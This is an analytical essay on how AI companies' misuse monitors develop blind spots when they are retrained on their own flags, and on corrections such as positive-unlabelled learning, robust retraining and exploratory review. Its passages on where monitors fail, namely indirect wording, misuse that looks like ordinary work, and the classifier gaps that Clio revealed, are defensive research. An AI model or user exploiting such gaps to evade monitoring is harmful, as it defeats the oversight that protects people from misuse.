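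Take 100 such accounts, 90 of them misuse, with a current score of 0.5 and an *r* of 5%. Outsiders expose 4.5 cases on average. Investigators examine half of the other 85.5 and confirm 42.75. The training data thus contain about 47 misuse labels for 100 accounts, and the next score is 0.47. In general,

next score = *mr* + *m*(1 − *r*) × old score.

This is Hardt's rule with *mr* as the stable signal and *m*(1 − *r*) as the feedback coefficient. The score settles at *mr* / (1 − *m*(1 − *r*)). The table shows how the score changes for a monitor that starts with the correct score of 0.9.

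| Chance of discovery without the monitor | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Retraining alone makes an initially accurate monitor inaccurate, even though users' behavior hasn't changed. Without any outside discovery, the monitor eventually stops detecting the pattern completely. A modest amount of outside discovery helps a great deal, including when the pattern starts as a blind spot. With *r* at 5%, a score rises from 0.05 to 0.19 after five rounds and 0.26 after ten, but it can't rise past 0.31, about a third of the true rate. Keeping old cases in the training set would slow these changes but wouldn't alter the final scores.

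The monitor can also rank patterns wrongly. Hardt shows that when the feedback coefficient differs from case to case, each case settles at its own multiple of its signal. For example, the pattern above, at *m* = 0.9 and *r* = 5%, settles at 0.31. A scam pattern of which only half is misuse, but whose victims report half of all cases, settles at 0.33. Because victims complain about scams, the monitor would rank the scam pattern slightly higher, even though the other pattern is far more likely to be misuse.

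The illustration assumes that examination becomes gradually more likely as the score rises. Many teams probably use something closer to a cut-off, which gives the starting score a permanent effect. Suppose investigators examine all accounts that score at least 0.5 and only those, with *r* still at 5%. If the pattern starts at 0.6, investigators examine all of its accounts, and the score moves to 0.9 and stays there. If it starts at 0.4, only outside reports produce labels, and the score falls to 0.045 and stays there. The procedure and the population are the same in both cases, and an engineer who looked only at the training data would have no reason to doubt either score.

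### Dropping unexamined accounts, or letting the old monitor label them

Engineers could instead leave unexamined accounts out of the training data. In the gradual version of the illustration with no outside reports, this corrects the score at the next retraining. A low score leads investigators to examine fewer accounts, but nine out of ten of those they examine involve misuse, so the next score is 0.9. The examined accounts are a fair sample because only the score influenced which ones investigators chose.

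The method fails when there is a cut-off, because a pattern below it has no examined accounts to learn from. Hardt's requirement is then literally not met. If engineers drop unexamined accounts instead of counting them as benign, the pattern disappears from the data rather than staying there with wrong labels, and the monitor's score for it depends on whatever the model infers from other patterns. A few outside reports would bring the pattern back, but every reported account would be misuse, so the monitor might then overrate it.

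Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that such a gap can last indefinitely. They study a model that receives labels only for the cases it predicts to be positive, and that engineers retrain after every round on all the labels so far. In their example, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the stream, shares no features with the rest, and has a true value just above the cut-off. The model starts with a random, unbiased sample of labelled cases, but chance errors in that sample can push its estimate for this kind just below the cut-off. It then receives no more labels for this kind and never corrects the mistake, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

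If the model instead wrongly flags a harmless kind of case, it keeps receiving labels showing that those cases are harmless, and retraining would correct the mistake. Retraining on examined accounts therefore tends to correct false alarms but preserve misses. The theorem covers only kinds of case close to the cut-off, because a model trained on an unbiased first sample would rarely put other kinds on the wrong side of it. A misuse team has less protection, since it rarely starts from an unbiased sample, and a new kind of misuse may not appear in the first sample at all.

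A third option is to fill in the missing labels with the old monitor's own verdicts. Hardt analyses the equivalent practice in language models, training a new model partly on text the old one wrote. If all the data come from the old model, the new one matches it exactly, so a monitor's blind spot would stay the same size. If 5% of the labels for a pattern are fresh and reliable in every round, the error shrinks by 5% per round and takes about 14 rounds to halve. Higher overall accuracy does not prove that a blind spot is shrinking. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), classifiers retrained on a mixture of human labels and their predecessors' labels became more accurate overall while their bias increased.

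### Three causes of a lasting blind spot

A blind spot may persist because labels are missing, but also because investigators may focus on what the monitor flags or users may change their behaviour in response to detection. These causes often occur together, but they need different fixes.

The effect of attention is clearest in a model of policing. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine a single officer who covers two areas. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area, and a random draw each day decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of visits depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely. When the rates are 10% and 11%,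 the officer eventually spends almost all their time in the area with the higher rate.

Every label in this model is correct, and nobody records an unvisited area as free of crime. The problem is that the number of crimes found determines where the officer looks next, and that number depends on how often the officer has already looked there. A company would run the same risk if it divided investigators among fraud, hacking and influence operations according to how many cases each team had confirmed. The team with slightly more cases would get more staff and find more cases, and the other categories would look increasingly rare.

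Reports from residents weaken the loop in the model without removing it. If the two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, dividing visits in proportion to crime would give the quieter area 48% of them. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if reported crimes have half the weight in the data and 29% if they have a twentieth, and its share falls to zero with no reports. The model is crude, since it has one officer and ignores everything about a crime except that it happened. The formula still suggests that outside reports need substantial weight to keep visits roughly proportional to crime.

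Performative prediction was originally about changes caused by users' reactions. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, a study of bank fraud, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note that fraudsters constantly adapt to detection, so patterns learned in training can quickly become obsolete. Such a blind spot can open even if investigators have examined every past account, because the new behaviour did not exist at the time.

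Old activity logs, if the company kept them, can help show whether users adopted a newly discovered pattern to avoid the current monitor or whether nobody had examined the pattern before. If it was just as common before that monitor went into use, avoidance does not explain it, and the second explanation is likelier. Labelling some of the old accounts that show the pattern would then improve the next monitor. If the pattern appeared only afterwards, the same kind of labelling would teach engineers less, and the improvement might not last.

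### A simulation with bank fraud

Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect of missing labels over several rounds of retraining. They used more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large bank, spanning eight months, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A bank that blocks an application never learns whether it was fraud, and according to the study, banks commonly reuse blocked applications as examples of fraud when training later models.

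The simulation reproduced this practice. In each of four steps, the researchers trained a model on the earlier months, set its threshold to flag 5% of legitimate applications in a validation month, and tested it on a later month with the true labels. They moved forward one month between steps. Every application that previous models had flagged entered the data as fraud, including the legitimate ones. By the last step, the model was flagging 30% of legitimate applications from older customers, up from 8% at the first step, while the overall rate still appeared to be 5% in the validation data. Leaving out the oldest training data seemed to bring the apparent rate closer to the real one, but it widened the disparity between age groups.

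The bank lacks reliable labels for the applications it flagged, but it learns about the rest because undetected fraud eventually comes to light. An AI company normally has the opposite problem, because it examines what its monitor flagged and learns little about the rest. The simulation therefore shows false alarms accumulating, but not misses. It also shows, on realistic data, that a labelling shortcut can do serious damage within four rounds while the figures engineers routinely check still look good. An AI company would repeat the bank's mistake if it recorded automatically blocked requests as confirmed misuse.

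### The objection that the loop is weak in practice

All of these models assume that a new monitor learns mainly from what the old one found. Someone who builds monitors for an AI company might object that monitors also learn from written policies and synthetic examples. Engineers regularly rebuild them on newer base models, which are better at interpreting language and can recognise kinds of misuse that were absent from the training cases. Companies may also use many confirmed cases only to write rules by hand, not to train monitors.

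A monitor's training data need not depend on which accounts the last monitor flagged. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as language models trained on synthetic data, which developers generate from a written list of principles. Developers also rely on more than the monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that they first train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and that separate monitors are now standard for the most advanced models because this training does not prevent all misuse.

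In terms of Hardt's rule, synthetic data strengthen the stable signal, and a small amount has a large effect. In the earlier example, 90% of a pattern is misuse, the chance of examination rises gradually with the score, and unexamined accounts are counted as benign. If synthetic examples labelled at the true rate make up a tenth of the training data for that pattern, the score settles at 0.47 instead of 0 when there is no outside discovery, and at 0.57 instead of 0.31 when outsiders expose 5% of cases. Both scores are still below the true rate of 0.9.

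Synthetic examples help only if somebody thought of the pattern when writing the policy or generating the examples. If nobody did, the synthetic data contain no examples of it, and the score settles at 0 or 0.31 as before. Synthetic examples of harmless behaviour that resemble the pattern could push the score lower. The objection is therefore convincing for misuse that a policy describes, such as requests for help with a known type of weapon. It is much less convincing for misuse that looks like ordinary work, such as the small web-development tasks in one of Anthropic's Iranian cases, which is where blind spots are most likely.

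Recent evidence suggests that engineers shouldn't count on a better base model to narrow that gap by recognising harm that nobody described to it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and rewrote each in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. The four text-based monitors it compared flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The monitors and the models they guarded failed on the same requests, because both treated explicit wording as a sign of harm. Using two monitors together did not solve the problem.

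Those requests came from benchmarks rather than real users, and the study did not retrain any monitor on that monitor's own findings, so it provides no direct evidence about retraining loops. But it weakens the argument from generalisation. If monitors of different designs tend to miss the same indirect requests, replacing one with another won't necessarily bring those requests to investigators. A new base model can still make a large difference if it raises a pattern's score from just below the cut-off to just above it, because investigators then start to examine the pattern and produce labels for it.

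The loop is probably weak for misuse that a company's policies describe, and for misuse with victims who complain. The objection gives little reason to expect a weak loop for misuse that is quiet, indirect and absent from the policies. No one knows how much real misuse falls into that group.

### Measuring the loop

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a way to measure feedback in a running system and piloted it on a search engine's live model. They add a small random amount to each prediction before the system acts on it, then check whether the next predictions are higher where that amount was positive. Because the amounts are random, only feedback can produce such a connection. If adding 0.02 to a score raises the next one by 0.01 on average, the feedback coefficient is 0.5.

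A misuse team could also add random amounts to the scores that decide which accounts to examine. Because retraining on one account's label affects how the monitor scores similar accounts, the team would have to group similar accounts, add the same random amount to every score in a group, and compare the groups after the next round of retraining.

Hardt describes a way to calculate the feedback coefficient without an experiment. When the rule holds, each change in a score equals the previous change multiplied by the coefficient, so dividing one change by the one before it gives the coefficient. In the invented illustration with *r* at 5%, the score falls by 0.086 in the first round and 0.073 in the second, and the ratio gives the correct coefficient of 0.855. The calculation fails if the stable signal or the feedback changes between rounds. At an AI company both would probably change, because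 users, products and base models all change within months.

Another weakness of both methods is that they detect a loop only while it is still changing scores. Once a pattern's score has settled far below a cut-off, adding a small random amount will never raise it enough for anyone to examine the pattern, so the experiment would find no feedback. Hardt's calculation would also find none, because the score has stopped changing. A team that found no feedback might have a monitor that works well or a blind spot that became stable years ago.

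A comparison of two monitors would be more decisive. Engineers would build both from the same base model, policies and synthetic data, but train only one on the confirmed cases and the usual benign labels as well. They would test both on accounts that investigators had chosen at random and examined, including unflagged ones. If the monitor with the added data caught less of the unfamiliar misuse, retraining on that data would be doing harm. If it caught as much or more, the objection would have passed a serious test, at least for one round of retraining.

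A literature search turned up no published study that measures the loop in an AI company's monitors, by this comparison or any other method. A company may have run such a test without publishing it.

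## Correcting the training data without new investigations

A team can start to weaken the loop before measuring it. Several corrections use records the company already holds, so they take some engineering time but no investigator time. Most also require an assumption about the unexamined accounts, and their value depends mainly on whether that assumption is believable.

### Keeping three statuses instead of two

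The easiest correction is to record in the training set whether each account is confirmed misuse, examined and cleared, or unexamined. In the invented example with 1,000,000 accounts, investigators confirmed 525, cleared 1,500 and never looked at 997,975. A database of bans would keep only the 525 confirmed cases. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the same loss of information in medicine, where doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results.

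The record for each examined account should include how the account (or the first account in its chain) came to light, and the monitor's version, the score and the cut-off at the time. The corrections below depend on these details, and engineers may be unable to reconstruct them once the company has replaced the monitor.

### Learning from confirmed and unlabelled accounts

Once engineers stop counting unexamined accounts as benign, they need a training method that can use accounts without labels. *Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on known positive cases and unlabelled cases that include both positives and negatives. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives an example from ecology, where researchers record sightings of a species, but the species may also live in places with no recorded sightings. *PUe* (2026) lists spam and malicious web addresses as other uses.

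These methods usually assume that the labelled positives are a random draw from all positives. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) defines this as every positive case having the same chance of a label, whatever its features. If investigators confirm half of the misuse within every pattern of behaviour, the share of accounts labelled as misuse is half the true share for each pattern. Engineers can correct for this by training a model to predict the label and doubling its scores.

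In the invented example, investigators confirmed 52.5% of all misuse, but 81% of the familiar kind and less than 10% of the unfamiliar kind. Even if someone told the company the correct overall figure, the correction would go wrong:

| | Familiar misuse | Unfamiliar misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 486 | 39 | 525 |
| Corrected, assuming a random draw | 926 | 74 | 1,000 |
| Real number | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

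Dividing every score by the same number corrects the total but leaves the mix of misuse as distorted as before. The monitor still ranks the same patterns highest, so its blind spot remains.

Detection usually produces this kind of distortion. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labelled positives may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A weaker assumption lets the chance of a label vary, but only with recorded features. According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), engineers can learn an unbiased classifier under that assumption if they understand how cases get their labels, and otherwise need further assumptions. A company understands this well for flags, because it has the scores and the cut-off, but much less well for referrals, which depend on whether a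 victim noticed the harm and knew where to report it.

These methods are also hard to tune. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many of them rely on known negatives to choose between versions of a model. The company has 1,500 known negatives, but the old monitor flagged all of them as suspicious, so a version that does well on them may do badly on ordinary accounts.

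### Weighting cases by one over their examination probability

Engineers can give more weight to the kinds of account that investigators examined less often. Each examined account gets a weight of one divided by its probability of being examined. An account with a one-in-four chance counts as four accounts, representing itself and three similar ones that investigators didn't examine.

Suppose investigators in the invented example have time for only 1,250 of the 2,000 flagged accounts. They examine the 1,000 with the highest scores and a random quarter of the other 1,000, and confirm 400 cases in the first group and 25 in the second. Without weighting, the lower-scoring group makes up 6% of the confirmed cases. Because only a quarter of that group was examined, each of its confirmed cases should count as four. The estimate is then 400 + (25 × 4) = 500 cases, the true number among flagged accounts,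 and the lower-scoring group's share rises to 20%. The Begg and Greenes correction uses the same kind of weighting, in which 83 examined patients represent 830.

This correction is sound for a backlog, provided that investigators choose accounts at random within each group and the company logs each account's chance of being chosen. If nobody logged those chances, engineers can estimate them with a second model that predicts which accounts investigators examine. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this prediction has no selective-labels problem, because the company knows for every account whether someone examined it.

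Weighting fails for the 998,000 unflagged accounts. Without a referral, their probability of examination is zero, so their weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. The software won't report an error, because none of these accounts was examined and so there is none to weight. The weighted data will describe only the flagged accounts.

Using the 25 cases that came from referrals alone doesn't solve this. Outsiders report 5% of misuse, so each case should have a weight of 20, and 25 × 20 gives the 500 cases that the monitor missed. But that 5% is the chance of a report *given that the account is misuse*, which the company's records don't contain. Engineers can see from the records that 25 of the 998,000 unflagged accounts were examined. Using that rate gives each case a weight of 39,920 and again leads to the absurd conclusion that every unflagged account is misuse.

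Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Don't Throw It Away!* that weighting can make training unstable when the chance of a label is small, even if it isn't zero. If an account had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being examined, a wrong verdict on it counts a thousand times. Capping the weights would reduce the instability but bring back some of the original bias.

The weights also cannot correct for anything that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues tested this with 10,459 approved home loans whose repayment was known. They hid some outcomes according to simulated decisions that depended partly on a variable missing from the data. Weighting by the recorded features did about as well as no correction.

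### Trusting cases on which experts agree

Human judgement can supply labels where weighting fails. De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict whether experts will investigate a case. If the predicted chance is very low (below 5% in their experiments), they assume the experts are right not to investigate and label the case negative. They then weight the remaining cases as above.

They tried this on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports had a known outcome, which was whether the child went into care outside the home within two years. Adding the borrowed labels did not change overall accuracy, probably because the model could confidently predict only a few of the decisions not to investigate. In a second version with partly artificial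 labels, where experts did reliably dismiss harmless cases, the added labels helped a lot. The improvement did not show up when the model was tested only on the originally labelled cases.

The method assumes that experts are correct when they agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that agreement may come from shared mistakes or biases, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. Apparent agreement may also come from one person. If a single night-shift worker handles all calls of a certain type, a model can confidently predict the decisions on those calls even though no one else has judged them. To guard against this, the researchers measure how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and trust only predictions that hardly depend on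 any one expert.

A misuse team could defend the assumption for flags that several investigators have briefly checked and dismissed, but not for unflagged accounts. The call workers had at least heard about every case they dismissed, whereas no investigator has assessed the 998,000 accounts that the monitor did not flag. If engineers treated the lack of a flag as expert agreement, they would again be counting unexamined accounts as benign.

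### Using differences between investigators

Disagreement can also be informative. A small hypothetical example shows how Chen and colleagues' method uses random assignment to strict and lenient investigators.

Suppose two investigators are each randomly assigned 1,000 similar flagged accounts, so the two groups should contain about the same amount of misuse. The first examines 400 accounts and confirms 240 cases, and the second examines 600 and confirms 340. The second investigator's 200 extra examinations produced 100 extra cases, a rate of 50%. The exact version of the method uses 50% as the rate of misuse among all the accounts. Dividing each investigator's confirmed cases by the number of accounts examined would instead give 60% for the first and 57% for the second.

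That step requires more than random assignment. Among accounts with the same recorded features, the second investigator's greater willingness to open a case must be unrelated to how likely the account is to be misuse. Chen and colleagues think this assumption is often too strong, so they calculate bounds without it. The second investigator confirmed misuse in 340 of 1,000 accounts and left 400 unexamined, so between 340 and 740 are misuse. The first investigator's results give a wider range, 240 to 840, which doesn't narrow the bounds. Chen and colleagues then train a classifier to perform as well as possible in the worst case within the bounds.

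In Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, which simulated ten decision-makers, the version with bounds was more accurate than the exact version even when the stronger assumption was true. They suggest this is because the exact version divides one estimated quantity by another, which is often unstable. The advantage over training on the visible labels alone grew as the hidden variable influenced the decisions more.

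A misuse team could use this method on its flags if it assigned them to investigators at random. Many teams probably assign them by language, region or type of harm, so investigators see different kinds of accounts, and the comparison works only within groups of accounts that share those features. Chen and colleagues also assume that every kind of account has some chance of being labeled, so the method can't be used for unflagged accounts, which have no such chance.

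### Filling in the missing labels by repeated estimation

Chang and Wiens use *expectation-maximisation*, a standard technique for data with missing values. They train one model on tested patients to predict illness and another to predict who gets tested. The first model then fills in a probability of illness for each untested patient. The researchers retrain it on the real and filled-in labels, with an added term that lowers the estimate for untested patients who resemble tested ones. They repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

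The method requires that the recorded features are enough to predict illness, and that nothing unrecorded affects both illness and testing. It is designed for cases where some recorded trait, such as a patient's sex, affects testing but not illness. For a company, account language might be such a trait if investigators examined fewer accounts in languages they didn't read, and if misuse was equally common in those languages after accounting for the other features. Referrals fit these requirements less easily because a victim's complaint is directly connected to the misuse.

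In a simulation where a quarter of people were tested, the method reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested people as healthy. Training on tested people alone did slightly better, at 0.815. The method's main benefit was a smaller difference in accuracy between groups, but none of the methods reduced that difference well when very few people were tested. In the invented monitoring example, investigators examine only about 0.2% of accounts.

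Chang and Wiens state that their method cannot learn where the probability of testing is zero. In that case, the added term has no effect, and the model trains on its own guess. For unflagged accounts, this amounts to using the monitor's own predictions as labels in its blind spot.

### Putting bounds on the missing labels

Robust retraining, from Valdrighi and colleagues, is more cautious. Engineers set a lower and an upper bound on the probability that each unexamined case is positive, rather than guessing its label. They use the real labels for examined cases and train against roughly the worst outcome that the bounds allow for the others.

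The bounds come from similar examined cases and a *smoothness constant*, which limits how fast the probability of misuse can change as the features change. Suppose 80% of examined accounts of a certain kind involve misuse and the constant is 0.15. For an unexamined account at a distance of 2 from them, the probability can differ from 80% by at most 30 percentage points, so it lies between 50% and 100%. At a distance of 6, the range is 0 to 100%, so the examined accounts provide no information.

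With no information, the training objective is lowest at a score of 50%. This prevents the runaway scores of the two-point counterexample, where the parameter would stay at about 0.1 instead of rising to the limit. But a monitor that gave hundreds of thousands of ordinary accounts a score of 50% would be useless, so the method needs fairly narrow bounds.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that robust retraining stays within a limited distance of the stable point that retraining would reach if every label were visible. The limit is smaller when fewer cases lack labels and when the bounds are tighter. They don't prove that the method settles on a single model.

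### The lending experiment

The researchers tested the method on a simulated lender that learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. Each round had 100,000 applicants, with credit scores drawn from real American data. The lender accepted those whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50%, then retrained its model. The model's predictions also changed applicants' later credit scores. The training objective included a penalty for differences in average scores between Black and white applicants. The researchers ran the simulation for 400 rounds and repeated it with ten random seeds.

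They compared robust retraining with several alternatives, measuring how far each model's parameters were from the stable solution with full labels. Robust retraining stayed closest, at an average distance of 0.212, and its prediction error and disparity between groups were close to those of the full-label model. Training on accepted applicants alone ended farther away. Adding data from earlier deployments, for a total of three rounds, did little better. Keeping more old cases may therefore do little to fix a blind spot, since old cases chosen by similar rules mostly have the same gaps.

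The *doubly robust estimator*, which combines predicted outcomes with weighting, diverged. It requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, but a cut-off gives many applicants no chance. To run it, the researchers used the predicted chance of repayment in place of the chance of acceptance. As a result, accepted applicants, whose real chance of acceptance was 100%, received weights of up to 2, and rejected applicants still had no outcomes.

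A monitor closer to the full-label model doesn't necessarily make better decisions. In two further versions of the experiment with stronger feedback, the expectation-maximisation method performed as well as the full-label model despite being farther from it. The experiment is stronger evidence that robust retraining avoids severe failure than that it produces the best monitor.

The result of 0.212 also depends on the lender knowing the smoothness constant, which was 0.15. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that a lender cannot learn this constant from data selected by a threshold, because two populations can look identical above the threshold and differ below it. They therefore tried other values, including one estimated from 2,000 applicants whom the lender accepted at random.

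| Constant used | Source | Distance from the full-label solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | Half the true value | 0.159 |
| 0.15 | True value | 0.212 |
| 0.225 | One and a half times the true value | 0.282 |
| 0.287 | Estimate from 2,000 random acceptances | 0.363 |

The estimate was nearly twice the true value, partly because it was designed to err on the high side. Robust retraining still remained closer than the alternatives, and the prediction error rose by only 0.001. Setting the constant too low brought the model even closer, but the guarantee no longer holds because the true probability may lie outside the bounds. An engineer without the missing labels could not tell whether it did.

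A misuse team would find the constant much harder to justify than a lender would. Repayment changes fairly gradually with a credit score, but one detail in a conversation can separate a security test from an intrusion. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two conversations. A small random sample would help the team less than it helped the lender. By the end of the simulation, the lower and upper bounds on the repayment rate of rejected applicants averaged about 16% and 24%, so even a modest sample would include many people who repaid. In the invented monitoring example, more than a third of random samples of 2,000 unflagged accounts would contain no misuse.

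### Two populations with the same records

All these methods start from the same logs and labels, which can be identical in two very different situations. In the invented example, 400 accounts engage in unfamiliar misuse, and investigators confirm 39 of them. Now suppose that another 3,600 unexamined accounts also engage in it. The logs, flags, referrals and investigators' verdicts are the same in both cases, and only the true status of the unexamined accounts differs.

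The monitor catches 50% of all misuse in the first situation and 11% in the second. With the same settings, any of the methods would produce the same new monitor in both situations, because the data would be the same. Engineers can choose assumptions that favour one situation over the other, but they cannot determine from their records whether they chose correctly. To find out, someone has to examine accounts that the monitor did not flag and nobody reported.

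## Examining activity that no monitor flagged

*Exploration* means examining activity that the monitor did not flag, in order to learn whether it was misuse. It can distinguish two populations whose existing records are identical. In the pair just described, a random check of 2,000 unflagged accounts from each population would find about one case of misuse in the first and about eight in the second.

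### A procedure for exploratory review

The team first decides whether a single review covers a message, a conversation or an account. Messages are quick to read but rarely contain enough evidence. Even a whole conversation can contain too little. In Anthropic's dating-app case, reviewers who judged conversations one by one would probably have cleared nearly all of them. Reviewing whole accounts takes longer but reveals more. The choice of unit also affects who gets reviewed. If the team draws conversations at random, an account with 1,000 conversations is about 1,000 times as likely to come up as an account with one, and the team has to adjust for that when it calculates a catch rate by account.

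The next step is to set a fixed number of exploratory reviews for each retraining round. Otherwise, investigators with urgent flagged cases will postpone these reviews, and the ones they skip are unlikely to be random.

The team then gives every account a known chance of review greater than zero. The chances don't have to be equal. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) note in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a fixed rule, such as taking every *n*th case, would also work in place of a random draw. A random draw is safer when users might guess the rule. Some accounts can't be reviewed at all, such as those on the biology platform whose traffic ran through a service that retains no data. The team should list these exclusions, because its estimates won't cover them.

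Reviewers examine the selected accounts without seeing the monitor's score. If they knew that an account had scored low, they might read it less carefully, and their verdicts would partly repeat the monitor's. Putting flagged and unflagged accounts in the same queue helps hide which is which. It is uncertain how much seeing the score would affect reviewers. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), which draws on experience at the travel site Booking.com, lists as an open question whether explanations of a model's output bias the investigators who see them.

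Finally, the team records each account's chance of selection next to the verdict, so that engineers can weight the data correctly.

### Unflagged accounts and blocked requests

Reviewing an unflagged account allows no additional harm, because the company was already letting the account operate. The review takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy, but it can only increase the chance that the company stops any misuse.

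A monitor that blocks requests is harder to test. Investigators can read a blocked request and sometimes see that the monitor stopped a legitimate scientist. But to learn what the user would have done with an answer, the company has to let through some requests that the monitor would have blocked. Tax and colleagues describe the usual method in e-commerce, a control group in which the company approves a certain percentage of transactions whatever the model predicts. This produces unbiased labels, but the company knowingly lets some fraud through. They also discuss less costly versions that favour transactions where approval is expected to cost little or where the model is most uncertain.

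An online shop can estimate how much money a control group will cost it. An AI company might likewise accept the harm from answering a random share of blocked requests for spam, but it could hardly justify doing the same with requests about making a virus more transmissible.

Much research on exploration concerns lenders and courts, where exploring means lending to someone who may default or releasing someone who may reoffend. Kilbertus and colleagues say that releasing defendants by a coin flip would be unethical. A misuse team does not face this problem when it examines unflagged accounts, so it can explore much more freely than a court.

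### How many reviews it takes

In the invented example, 500 of the 998,000 unflagged accounts misuse the model. If the company reviews 2,000 unflagged accounts at random, it will find one misuse account on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. If it finds none, it can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 1,500 unflagged accounts misuse the model, and so that its monitor catches at least 25% of misuse. It would need to review about 6,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding even one case.

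Suppose a second signal picks out 5% of the unflagged accounts, and these 49,900 accounts include 300 of the 500 that misuse the model. The signal might be an unusual payment pattern or the kind of institution the user seems to work for. If the team spends all 2,000 reviews on this group, it finds 12 cases on average. Each reviewed account represents about 25 in the group, so the team's estimate of misusing accounts in the group averages 300, the correct number. Random review of all unflagged accounts would take about 24,000 reviews to find as many cases.

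The other 200 misuse accounts now have no chance of review. The team would estimate that the monitor missed 300 accounts rather than 500, and that it caught 63% of misuse accounts rather than 50%. The team could not detect this error from its records, and the next monitor would get no new labels for whatever those 200 accounts are doing. To avoid this, the team can reserve some reviews for accounts outside the group.

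| Where the 2,000 reviews go | Cases found, on average | Accounts each case represents | Average estimate of missed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all unflagged accounts | 1 | 499 | 500 |
| Only the group with the second signal | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| 1,500 in the group, 500 outside it | 9 inside, 0.1 outside | 33 inside, 1,896 outside | 500 |

The split in the last row gives the right answer on average but is erratic. About nine times out of ten, the 500 outside reviews find nothing, and the estimate stays near 300. When they find a case, it adds about 1,900 to the estimate, and the catch rate appears to be 19%.

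The outside reviews become more useful as their results accumulate. If one round finds no misuse, there could still be about 5,700 misuse accounts outside the group, but after ten such rounds the limit falls to about 570, provided that the amount of misuse has stayed roughly constant. Without these reviews, the team could not tell whether its second signal picks out most of the missed misuse or only a small part of it.

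### Uncertain and unusual accounts

Dividing accounts into groups and sampling each group at its own rate is called *stratified sampling*. The company can group accounts by any signal it has for all of them. If the signal is inaccurate, the estimate will still be right on average, but some reviews will be wasted. Another text-based monitor might be a poor choice of signal, given the evidence that such monitors tend to miss the same indirect requests.

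*Uncertainty sampling* sends reviewers the cases that are hardest for the current model to classify. It finds more misuse than random review, but mostly among cases the model already scores as somewhat suspicious. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among 2.4 million payment cards, 0.35% of those with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards and 62% of those above 0.99. The paper also cites earlier research in which uncertainty sampling adapted well to changes close to the model's decision boundary, while random sampling did better with changes far from it. A blind spot is often far from the boundary, because the monitor gives the activity a very low score.

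Tax and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by a lack of data from uncertainty caused by a real overlap between fraudulent and honest behaviour. Reviewing uncertain cases helps only with the first kind. If security testers and intruders make the same request for a network scan equally often, labelling another hundred of these requests will not reduce the model's uncertainty.

*Anomaly detection* looks for activity that differs from the normal pattern, so it can find a kind of misuse that has no labels. But ordinary users also behave in new ways when the product changes, and Tax and colleagues warn that treating every outlier as suspicious causes spikes of false alarms. Carcillo and colleagues tested six standard anomaly detectors on card fraud, and all had very low accuracy. The method is particularly unlikely to find misuse that resembles ordinary work.

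### Clio and disagreements with the safety classifiers

Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by content before anyone decides which ones are suspicious (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the user's task. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

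Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of conversations on Claude.ai and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. In clusters with high ratings but few flags, the classifiers may have missed concerning conversations.

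The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison also revealed false alarms, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

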